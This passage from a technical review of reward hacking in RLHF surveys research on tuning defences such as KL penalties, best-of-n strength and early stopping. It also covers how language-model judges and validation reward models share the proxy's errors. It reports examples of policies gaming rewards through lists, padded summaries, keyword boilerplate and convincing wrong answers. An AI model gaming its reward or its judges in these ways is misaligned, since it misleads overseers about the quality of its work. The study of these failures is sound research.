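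*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad the failure can be with two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1 and 74.7 per cent on one of them, HelpSteer3). The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other benchmarks.

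Lai and colleagues attribute this to reward models making the right choice for the wrong reasons. In their example, a reward model rightly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but only because the comforting reply has bullet points. The choice counts as correct on the recorded pair, but a policy optimised against that model can learn just to write bullet points. When RRM-32B chose correctly on HelpSteer3, its reasons failed to match the reference reasons 59 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

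Across all the reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's final performance was between 0.22 and 0.38. A stricter score, which also required sound reasons, had a correlation of at least 0.92. I would not rely heavily on either figure, because they come from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to give sound reasons. The stricter score also needs reference reasons, which here came from Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't be computed from recorded preferences alone.

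### Would better pairs help?

The choice of test pairs makes a large difference. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test from mathematics problems. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 draws for 14 reward models and measured the gap between the proxy and true reward curves. Tests with one right and one wrong solution per problem explained between 1 and 82 per cent of the variation in this gap.

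The worst tests paired short human solutions with long machine-written ones, so a reward model could score well or badly by reacting to length. The best tests used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, and a reward model succeeded only if it scored every correct solution above every incorrect one. These tests explained 94 per cent of the variation for one policy and 84 per cent for the other. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its tests correlate better with best-of-n and reinforcement learning results than other benchmarks do.

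So a developer can make held-out data more useful by labelling several varied responses per prompt. But Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test purely because it predicts overoptimisation. One test explained nearly 90 per cent of the overoptimisation gap but 74 per cent of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another explained 83 per cent of that variation. They could identify the good tests only because mathematics problems have right answers, and measuring the gap for a single reward model took more than 500,000 model inferences.

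*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues for taking the test responses from the model that the developer is about to optimise, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs on its training prompts, and accuracy on other text may mislead. When Wen and colleagues tried this, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning. The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one for reinforcement learning, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. Wen and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further.

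Responses from the model before optimisation may help so little because they are still ordinary responses. The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. The researchers collected responses throughout a reinforcement learning run, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and used a gold reward model to judge which was better. They called a response "supported" if every token in it had a non-zero probability under the next-token distribution of the reward model's training data.

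The proxy agreed with the gold model 75.91 per cent of the time on supported responses, about as often as on the ordinary test set, but only 58.10 per cent of the time on unsupported ones, not far above chance. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. Held-out accuracy was therefore a good guide to the proxy's reliability on supported responses, but it increasingly overstated its reliability on the policy's responses as a whole.

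The researchers use the same distinction to avoid a penalty weight. Their method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. But a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so someone has to decide how small a probability counts as zero. Held-out responses can help a little, since a cut-off that rejects most of them is clearly too strict, but they can't be used to detect a cut-off that is too loose.

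Average scores on held-out prompts can mislead in a similar way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing the mean proxy and gold rewards misses differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence optimisation the most. It instead compares the full distributions of the two rewards, which requires gold scores.

### Reweighting old labels

Importance sampling can estimate the average rating of an optimised policy π from people's ratings of responses from the reference policy π₀. The developer multiplies each rating by the weight w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) before averaging, so a response that π produces ten times as often as π₀ counts ten times as much. The estimate is right on average, provided that π₀ can produce every response that π can. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) presents importance sampling as the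 simplest way to evaluate a policy from data that another policy generated.

For best-of-n the weight is n·u^(n−1), where u is the proxy percentile, so the developer can estimate it from unlabelled samples. But a few labels get most of the weight. A common rule takes the effective sample size to be the number of labels divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is the integral of n²u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, which is n²/(2n − 1).

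| n | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 750 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 306 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 121 |
| 64 | 32.3 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

If each rating is a yes or no, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, then 31 effective labels give a standard error of 0.09. In the worked example, true reward differs by 0.11 between the best setting, n = 6, and a badly hacked one, n = 64, so 1,000 old ratings would barely be enough to distinguish them. The same ratings would give a much better comparison of n = 2 with n = 6, which may be all that a developer who only draws a handful of responses needs.

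Most old data consists of preferences between two responses, with no rating for either. If both responses came from the reference policy, the developer can estimate how often π would beat π₀ by weighting each comparison by w for one of the two responses. If they came from other models, calculating the weights requires the probabilities those models gave to the responses, which developers often do not have.

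For a trained policy, the loss can be much worse. The mean squared weight under π₀ equals the mean weight under π. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of w is at least e raised to the mean of log w, and the mean of log w under π is the KL divergence. So

mean squared weight ≥ e^KL.

At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 1,000 labels are worth at most 368. At 3 nats they are worth at most 50, and at 10 nats less than a twentieth of one label. The true values may be far lower. Ai2's run for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model stayed below 1 nat.

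Jiang and Xie derive the same exponential growth from the number of steps. If the probability ratio can be as large as C at each step, the weight can reach C^H over H steps, and the error bound grows with the square root of that weight. They call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. For a response of 200 tokens, a ratio of only 1.05 per token gives a weight of about 17,000. The bound stays manageable only when C is within about 1/H of 1, so the policy must have hardly changed.

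### Evaluating a policy without running it

Offline reinforcement learning, the subject of Jiang and Xie's survey, faces a similar problem. Researchers train policies on existing records, such as those of patients or customers, when a trial run could do harm, so they too must choose between candidate policies without trying them out. This choice is easy in ordinary supervised learning, because the measured error on m held-out examples is within √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ, however complicated the model. Importance sampling gives a similar guarantee for policies, but its bound includes the exponential term.

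Fitted Q evaluation is the main way to avoid that term. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π. The researcher starts with an arbitrary guess for Q. For each recorded step, they compute a target by adding the reward received to the current guess for the next state, averaged over the actions π would take there and slightly discounted. They fit a new function to these targets by least squares, then repeat with that function as the current guess. Averaging the final function over starting states and π's first actions estimates π's performance. A developer could do this for the policies trained at each strength and keep the one with the highest estimate.

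The method avoids multiplying a long chain of probability ratios, but it needs data that cover the states and actions π visits, and fitted functions that suit the problem. Jiang and Xie stress that, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, it is often not enough for the family of functions to contain the exact answer. The family is therefore another setting that has to be chosen well without a trial run.

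Much of the advantage also disappears for text. Jiang and Xie illustrate the advantage with a problem that has one state and two actions. There are exponentially many sequences of actions, but they all pass through the same state, so a moderate amount of data is enough to evaluate any policy. In language generation, the state is everything written so far. Once two responses differ by one token, they never share a state again, so the method's inferences about new text depend on how well the fitted function generalises.

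The simplest version treats a whole response as one action, followed by one rating. There is no next state, so the target is the rating, and fitted Q evaluation becomes ordinary regression of ratings on responses. The developer therefore trains another reward model on the old labels and uses it to score the optimised outputs. This model will be least reliable on the unfamiliar responses that caused the original problem, although training it on separate data may lead it to make different mistakes from the first model.

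## Can a second reward model or a language-model judge replace the gold labels?

A second reward model or a language-model judge can score the outputs the policy produces at each candidate defence strength. Old preference pairs cannot be used for this because they do not contain those outputs. But the second model or judge can replace gold labels only to the extent that its errors differ from the proxy's. When the two share an error, both scores rise as the policy exploits it, and the developer chooses a defence that is too weak.

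### The procedure

The developer splits the preference data by prompt into two parts, then trains the proxy on one and a validation reward model on the other. They optimise against the proxy at several strengths, or save checkpoints during a single run. For each strength or checkpoint, they generate responses to the same development set of prompts and average the validation model's scores. They keep the one with the highest average.

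Unlike accuracy on held-out pairs, this average depends on every hyperparameter, including the KL weight and the stopping time. For best-of-n it also takes little compute, because one large pool of responses per prompt can be reused for every n. Every setting must be scored on the same prompts, because reward scores have an arbitrary zero for each prompt, which cancels only when the prompts match. The validation model can be wrong about many individual responses without distorting the comparison, as long as its errors do not favour one setting over another.

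Dividing a large dataset does little harm. Under the √(log M) rule that Aouad and colleagues found, cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 would lower the best achievable gain by about 3 per cent.

A language-model judge needs no preference data. The developer prompts it to compare each response with the reference policy's response to the same prompt, and keeps the setting with the highest win rate. The order of the responses can bias a judge, so in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed their judge each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Below, "checker" means either a validation reward model or a judge.

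### An early split test

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this design in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to study how far they could trust their reward models. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against one model and scored them with the other. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored every policy with validation models of all seven sizes. The KL penalty, which they thought might be unnecessary, had a weight of only 0.001, so the length of training was the main limit on optimisation.

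The scores from the reward model used in training and the validation model agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model gave higher scores, and the gap widened. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

A gap of this kind shows that the proxy is overestimating the reward, but not when to stop optimising. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the policies in this experiment improved by both measures even as the gap opened. In the worked example, the gap between proxy and true reward also grows, from 0.05 before any optimisation to 0.20 at the best n and 0.44 at n = 64, and nothing about its growth marks where the true reward peaks. The developer therefore has to look for a peak in the checker's score.

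Bai and colleagues warned that their results were not conclusive, because the two reward models might fail in the same way. They considered it more rigorous to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy. When they did this for a later set of models, the crowdworkers found considerably less improvement than the reward model had predicted. Much of the difference arose because the predictions were based on the policy's single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with it. So even a checker with none of the proxy's errors can mislead if the development set is unlike real use.

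### How much shared error is too much?

In the worked example, the proxy reward is u and the true reward is u − 0.5u⁹, so the proxy's error is 0.5u⁹. Suppose a checker repeats a share s of that error. Its score is then u − 0.5(1 − s)u⁹, and its average under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − 0.5(1 − s) · n/(n + 9).

This average peaks where (n + 9)/(n + 1) = √(4.5(1 − s)). The left side is always above 1, so there is no peak once s reaches about 78 per cent, where 4.5(1 − s) falls to 1.

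| Share of the proxy's error in the checker | n at the checker's peak | True reward at that n | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0.657 | 100% |
| 25% | 9 | 0.650 | 97% |
| 50% | 15 | 0.625 | 84% |
| 60% | 22 | 0.602 | 73% |
| 70% | 48 | 0.559 | 52% |
| 75% | 131 | 0.525 | 36% |
| 78% or more | no peak | about 0.50 at n = 1,000 | 26% |

A checker with half of the proxy's error is still useful. The developer draws more than twice as many samples as they should but keeps 84 per cent of the gain. Results worsen quickly as the checker's share of the proxy's error increases. Above a share of 78 per cent, the checker's score keeps rising with n indefinitely, so the developer picks the largest n they are willing to try, as they would with the proxy.

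The 78 per cent limit is specific to this example. If true reward is u − 0.5u⁹⁹, so that the error affects only the very highest-ranked responses, the checker's score has a peak until the checker shares 98 per cent of the proxy's error. In both cases, sharing the proxy's error makes the defence too weak. A checker that underrates high-scoring responses would make it too strong.

### Where shared errors come from

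Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Training the two reward models on separate halves of the data addresses overfitting, because it can expose errors that the proxy learned from the particular comparisons in its half. It may miss errors that come from the labellers' tastes, which both halves reflect, or from the base model, which the two reward models usually share.

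To measure the effect of the base model, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the text each was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model several times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size with nearly equal held-out accuracy. When they used one reward model for best-of-n and scored the chosen responses with the others, those from a different pretraining run gave much lower scores than those from the same run. The difference persisted at 3 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. They suggest that the experiment by Bai and colleagues may understate reward hacking because both of its reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

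Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that affected every reward model in an ensemble, even though the models came from separate pretraining runs. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

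The labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation turned that preference into a large increase in length. The preference data did not favour lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction when the outputs moved far from the models' training data.

This is a particular problem for choosing λ when the uncertainty penalty comes from an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part e specific to that model. With J reward models, the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(e)/J, while their disagreement depends only on Var(e). The penalty therefore discourages the policy from exploiting errors specific to one model,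 but not errors they all share. Another reward model of the same family probably shares most of the errors left to exploit, so it is a poor checker.

### Are language-model judges more independent?

Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and with a prompted PaLM-2 model that was not trained on that data. The PaLM-2 scores showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. This suggests that the T5 model overrated the policies, although PaLM-2 may have underrated them.

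A judge loses this advantage if it also labelled the preference data. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-Nano to label the comparisons for their chat experiments. They searched over the strength of each defence, trying KL weights from 0.03 to 0.15 on their smaller models. They used the same model's win rates for early stopping and for the final results. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 21.7 per cent without a defence, 27.6 per cent with a KL penalty and 29.2 per cent with their own method, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward.

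This is a sound simulation that uses GPT-4.1-Nano's judgments as the gold reward. A developer who used the same procedure to satisfy human users would find the errors the reward model made in learning the judge's preferences, but not the judge's errors about what those users prefer.

Researchers have recently measured how often different judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested them on preference pairs with trusted labels:

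| Judges | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|
| Ten judges made from five open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| One frontier model and one open-weight model | 0.07 |

Using a judge from another company helped little. The average correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors, but finds that having the same developer or base architecture further increases the overlap. A different type of judge can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors.

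These correlations can stand in for s in the worked example if the checker's error is s times the proxy's error plus an unrelated part, and the two errors are equally large overall. Under those assumptions, using one frontier judge to check another, with an average correlation between 0.40 and 0.56, would preserve roughly 78 to 93 per cent of the gain. An open-weight judge with a correlation of 0.07 would give almost the right n.

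The open-weight judges were right on about two-thirds of the pairs, and the frontier models on about nine-tenths. When choosing a setting, though, a judge's independent mistakes matter less than those it shares with the reward model, because independent mistakes average out over enough prompts. A weaker judge may therefore be the better checker if it is a different kind of model from the reward model.

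This reading is probably too optimistic, because the correlations come from ordinary benchmark pairs, while optimisation selects for responses that the proxy overrates. The shared part of the error was evidently much larger among the lists and padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Adding more judges soon stops helping. If the average correlation between judges is ρ, J judges carry about as much information as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas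 independent errors would have produced less than one such case. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Mixing strong and weak judges gives a panel more independent information but does not always make its verdicts more accurate. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel was more accurate than the three frontier models from different providers on safety comparisons (71.3 against 68.0 per cent) but less accurate on general ones (91.5 against 93.3 per cent).

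### Can the scores reveal the shared error?

Suppose a proxy scores responses as u and a checker scores them as u − 0.25u⁹. If the checker is exactly right, the best n is 15. If true reward is instead u − 0.5u⁹, the checker has half of the proxy's error and the best n is 6. Every score is the same in both cases, so no analysis of the scores can show which case is true.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, for any number of judges, detecting an error they all share requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors. This is because all the scores stay the same if we add some quantity to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error.

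If a stronger judge stands in for the gold labels, its mistakes enter the estimated error of every other judge, where they look exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two stand-ins solve this problem if their mistakes are unrelated to each other and to those of the judges being assessed. With 80 pairs of responses to maths problems, however, their method gave no useful limit on the damage from shared error, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

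They also compared two substitutes for the gold labels, from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended writing, where developers most need a substitute, switching from one plausible substitute to another could reverse the choice of defence strength.

### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates the decision of when to stop training on platforms that run many fine-tuning jobs at once. Its rule ends a job when the downstream evaluation score, such as a benchmark score or win rate, falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main simulation, 98.3 per cent of the runs it stopped were reward hacking. It stopped 99.3 per cent of the hacking runs and 1.5 per cent of the others. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss stopped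 only 38.3 per cent of the hacking runs.

Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, EvalStop's false-positive rate is about 2.3 per cent, slightly higher than the 1.5 per cent figure. The healthy runs behind that figure must include other types of fine-tuning, because a rule that stops every reinforcement learning run has a false-positive rate of only 64.5 per cent by the same count.

The simulation is also an easy test because each evaluation score is the run's true quality plus independent random noise, so the checker shares none of the proxy's error. Precision fell to 91 per cent at a noise level of 0.05 and to 81 per cent at 0.12, but these results cannot show whether a real checker's score would fall when quality does. In the worked example, the score from a checker with 80 per cent of the proxy's error never declines, so EvalStop would never stop the run.

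The simulated healthy runs also keep improving to the end, whereas real ones often level off. Once quality is flat, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. Over six evaluations, about as many as the default schedule allows, the chance of at least one such sequence is 52 per cent. Stopping a run that has levelled off loses little, but two consecutive falls do not prove reward hacking. More frequent evaluation catches real declines sooner but also creates more chances for a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

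### When the checker becomes a target

A checker that is reliable for one choice can become unreliable with repeated use, because choosing by its scores favours settings it overrates. Comparing a few strengths does little harm. Afrin and Shihab give a bound for picking the highest-scoring of K candidates, and the same argument applies to settings. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average. This bound is 2.1 standard deviations for 10 settings and 3.7 for 1,000.

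If each new attempt depends on earlier scores, the bound holds only if those scores do not help the search find responses that the checker overrates. This is hard to guarantee when a developer uses one checker for months to choose the data, the prompts and the defence. The search can find such responses without access to the checker's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise a judge's score. The resulting prompt made the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge rewarded, which raised the score without adding substance.

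Using the checker as the training reward does the most damage. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on grade-school maths with a small language model as the judge. Although the judge had the correct answers, accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent without a defence. When a program checked the answers instead, accuracy rose to 72.9 per cent.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies against judges that did not have the correct answers, in 12 combinations. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points, while the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, the acceptance rate rose from 62 to 100 per cent as accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. The wrong answers could look convincing. For example, one solution was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and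 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Once a checker has influenced training, the developer needs a new one to choose the strength of the defence, preferably built on a different base model. But some models are much easier to exploit than others. In Wang's experiments with the smaller policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families initially accepted between 16 and 28 per cent of wrong answers, but late in training they accepted 47, 76 and 89 per cent. Within each family the larger judge was harder to exploit. Wang tried to predict the differences from measurements made before training, but the results were inconclusive.

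The other common remedy is a final test that is not used for any earlier choice, including choices about the policy and the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9 per cent.

A final test can show that the chosen setting is bad, but if the developer then uses the test to choose another setting, it becomes a development set. A language model used as the final test may also miss the same faults as the earlier checkers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for held-out human judgements of the finished system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

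## How far does a small set of trusted labels go?

About a thousand trusted judgements are often enough to avoid a badly chosen strength. They are far too few to find the exact best strength, but this rarely matters because nearby settings perform almost as well. The procedure is the same as with a validation reward model, except that each output gets a trusted score. In published experiments, that score nearly always comes from a larger reward model, so these experiments are better evidence of how many labels tuning needs than of whether people would like the result.

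### Tuning on 1,000 prompts

*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) proposed MBR-BoN, which adds w · c to each response's reward. Here c is the response's closeness to the other sampled responses, and w is the closeness weight (β in the paper). The researchers sampled up to 128 responses per prompt and measured closeness by comparing vectors that represent the responses' meaning. At w = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-n. At a very large w the reward model has no influence, and the method becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique that returns the most typical of the sampled responses.

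To choose w, the researchers took 1,000 development prompts from each of three datasets. They tried values from 0.000001 to 20 and kept the one with the highest average score from Eurus, a reward model that served as the gold reward. The search itself takes very little computing. Generating 128 responses took 134 seconds and comparing them took 2, while trying another w only means adding up stored numbers again. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, they chose these values:

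| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 |
| SHP-XL | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| OASST | 20 | 20 | 20 |

For SHP-Large, the chosen w was 40 times larger on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts. A value tuned on one kind of prompt can therefore be far from the best value for another, even with the same policy and reward model. Differences between the rows are less informative, because the reward models' scores are on different scales.

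With OASST, the search gave 20 every time, the largest value in the grid, so the best value may be higher. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) later repeated the search with the same policy, proxy and gold reward in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They got 20 again on two of the datasets but 15 on the helpfulness prompts, so for those prompts at least, the best value is probably not far above 20.

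Eurus scored both the development prompts and the test prompts. The tests therefore show that a w tuned to Eurus's scores also raises those scores on new prompts, but not that people would prefer the responses. The best w also depends on which model is used as the gold reward. When Jinnai and colleagues kept SHP-Large as the proxy and used SHP-XL as the gold reward, the best w was close to 0. These two models rank responses similarly, with a correlation of 0.66, and probably share many errors. With OASST or PairRM as the gold reward, whose correlations with SHP-Large were only 0.29 and 0.20, the best w was between 0.1 and 1.

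The researchers repeated the search with smaller development sets. With only 10 prompts, the tuned method beat best-of-n, and the chosen w was close to the best. But 10 prompts can require many more than 10 labels, because different weights select different responses and each response needs a score. Choosing w was also easier than it would be with human judges, because Eurus always gives a response the same score, and its scores can reflect small differences that a yes-or-no judgement would miss. Performance also changed little over a wide range of w, so many values counted as close to the best.

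Jinnai and colleagues still call the need for a development set the method's drawback. They expect finding a good w automatically to be difficult, since there is no clear way to choose the equivalent weight in reinforcement learning or DPO either. Ichihara and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

### When the grid leaves out the right answer

Ichihara and colleagues tuned five regularised versions of best-of-n, including MBR-BoN, with five proxy reward models on the same three datasets. Tuning often gained nothing. MBR-BoN's win rate against ordinary best-of-n was between 49 and 51 per cent in 10 of the 15 combinations of reward model and dataset, although it reached 62.2 per cent in the best case.

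Of the 75 weights the searches chose, 43 were at one end of the grid, which ran from 0.0001 to 20. The clearest failure was a version that penalises a response for being improbable under the reference policy. The search picked the smallest weight, 0.0001, in all 15 cases. With SHP-XL on helpfulness prompts, this version won only 13.9 per cent of comparisons with best-of-n. A weight of 0 would have made it identical to best-of-n, with a win rate of 50 per cent by definition, but the grid did not include 0.

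Even a weight of 0.0001 can matter, because this penalty adds up over every token in a response. For one prompt, Jinnai and colleagues found penalties between 627 and 5,870 nats before weighting. At a weight of 0.0001, these would change the scores by up to 0.5 relative to each other, enough to override the reward model when its scores are close together. A grid should therefore always include no defence as an option.

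A chosen value at the edge of the tested range matters less when performance barely changes with the closeness weight. With PairRM as the proxy, the chosen weight was 20 on AlpacaFarm and 0.0001 on harmlessness prompts, yet the win rates were 50.7 and 50.0 per cent.

One of the simplest versions did about as well as MBR-BoN, with win rates from 49.9 to 54.8 per cent. It subtracts w divided by the response's length, which favours longer responses. If Eurus overrates long answers, tuning would exploit that error, and the result would count as an improvement because Eurus also scored the test.

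### Would a different set of prompts give the same answer?

*REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the stability of a tuned weight, although its method is not a defence against reward hacking. The method picks responses that suit a user's stated preference, such as a dislike of games. It compares the language model's probability of giving a response with and without the preference in the prompt, and a weight λ (unrelated to the uncertainty weight) controls how much the preference counts. As λ increases, responses follow the preference better but become less helpful, so an intermediate value is usually best, as it is for regularisation.

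The researchers set aside a fifth of each benchmark for validation, tried λ at 3, 10, 20 and 50, and compared the value that did best on the validation set with the one used for their main results. The two values matched in 7 of 8 cases. In the eighth, the value chosen by validation scored 0.2 points lower on the test questions.

This suggests that a modest validation set can be enough to choose a consistent value, but the test was easy. The benchmarks used for the main results included the validation questions, so some agreement was guaranteed. There were only four candidate values, and the best scored less than five points above the worst. The best weight also depended on the search method. On a role-playing benchmark, λ = 50 worked best for choosing among finished responses, while λ = 1 worked best for guiding a search step by step.

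### Solving for the best setting

HedgeTune, the procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best setting from a single sample of responses that have both proxy scores and true scores. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile u. Plotting the true scores against u then gives true reward as a function g(u). Since best-of-n selects percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), the expected true reward is

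F(n) = ∫ g(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Its derivative with respect to n is

F′(n) = ∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du.

HedgeTune solves for the n that makes this derivative zero. The factor 1 + n log u is positive when u is above e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 6 this threshold is about 0.85, so a slightly larger n moves probability from responses below the 85th percentile to responses above it. At the best n, this shift no longer changes the average true reward.

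In the worked example, g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹. For a power u^k, the integral in the derivative comes to k/(n + k)², so the equation to solve is

1/(n + 1)² = 4.5/(n + 9)².

Taking square roots gives (n + 9)/(n + 1) = 2.121, so n = 6.13. HedgeTune rounds this to 6, which is the correct answer.

Khalaf and colleagues derive similar equations for two other methods, best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws one response plus a random number of extra ones, so its strength can vary continuously. For soft best-of-n, the right temperature is the one at which a higher proxy percentile within a pool of draws no longer goes with a higher true reward on average. The formula in the main text omits the restriction to a single pool, but the appendix includes it. They report that solving the soft best-of-n equation was numerically unstable.

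Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting gold scores from a language-model judge or a reward model that is too slow for everyday use, but either may share the proxy's errors. They describe calibration as a one-time task, but their more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, which means about 10 million gold scores.

They also write that developers who have only preference data can still find a good setting by ordinary hyperparameter search. They do not test this, since they use gold scores to find every setting and report no search based on preferences alone.

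In the worked example, HedgeTune would need far fewer labels. With 1,000 yes-or-no judgements of responses drawn at random from the reference policy, its estimate of the best n would have a standard error of about 1.2. An error that large would lose about 1 per cent of the possible gain. If the best n were much larger, the same number of labels would give a worse estimate, because few of the random responses would come from the percentiles that most affect it. Reweighted ratings have the same problem.

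### Can the curve turn more than once?

HedgeTune relies on the theorem that expected true reward has at most one turning point. The worked example with an added u²⁰⁰ term has already provided one exception. A smaller correction at the top is enough to provide another. Suppose true reward is u − 0.4u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires. Best-of-n then earns

n/(n + 1) − 0.4n/(n + 10) + 0.2n/(n + 100).

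This peaks at 0.727 when n = 10, falls to 0.713 near n = 40, then rises towards 0.8. It passes its earlier peak after just over 100 draws.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting the shape of the curve from the slope of true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. Here the slopes are 1 and 17. Because both are positive, the rule predicts that more draws always help, which is wrong between 10 and 39 draws.

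The mistake is in how the proof uses a theorem by Karlin. Roughly, if a fixed function of u changes sign once, its average under best-of-n changes sign at most once as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to g(u) · (1/n + log u). That expression changes sign only once in u, but it is a different function for each n, so Karlin's theorem does not apply.

Integration by parts repairs the argument, because it gives the derivative in another form:

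F′(n) = ∫ g′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du.

Now n appears only in uⁿ, and Karlin's theorem applies to the rest. Since −log u is positive, the rest changes sign only where g′(u), the slope of true reward, does. Expected true reward therefore has no more turning points than true reward has as a function of the percentile. In the counterexample, true reward has two turning points, rising until the 86th percentile, falling until the 98th and then rising again.

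A root-finding algorithm can return the wrong n if there is a second turning point. In the counterexample, the derivative is zero at n = 9.85 and again at n = 39.3, the bottom of the dip, and Newton's method could return either one. Even when there is only one root, it is the worst setting if true reward falls before it rises. In some of their runs, Khalaf and colleagues saw true reward fall or stay flat at first and rise later, a pattern they call "reward grokking". To avoid both problems, the developer can use the scored sample to calculate F(n) at every n they might use, then pick the n with the highest F(n).

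### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a trusted judge either accepts or rejects each output, and true reward is the share that the judge accepts. A yes-or-no judgement has a variance of at most 0.25. With m judgements at each of two settings, the difference between their averages therefore has a standard error of at most √(0.5/m). For a true difference Δ to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs

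m = 1.92/Δ².

The table applies this to the worked example, comparing n = 6 with other settings.

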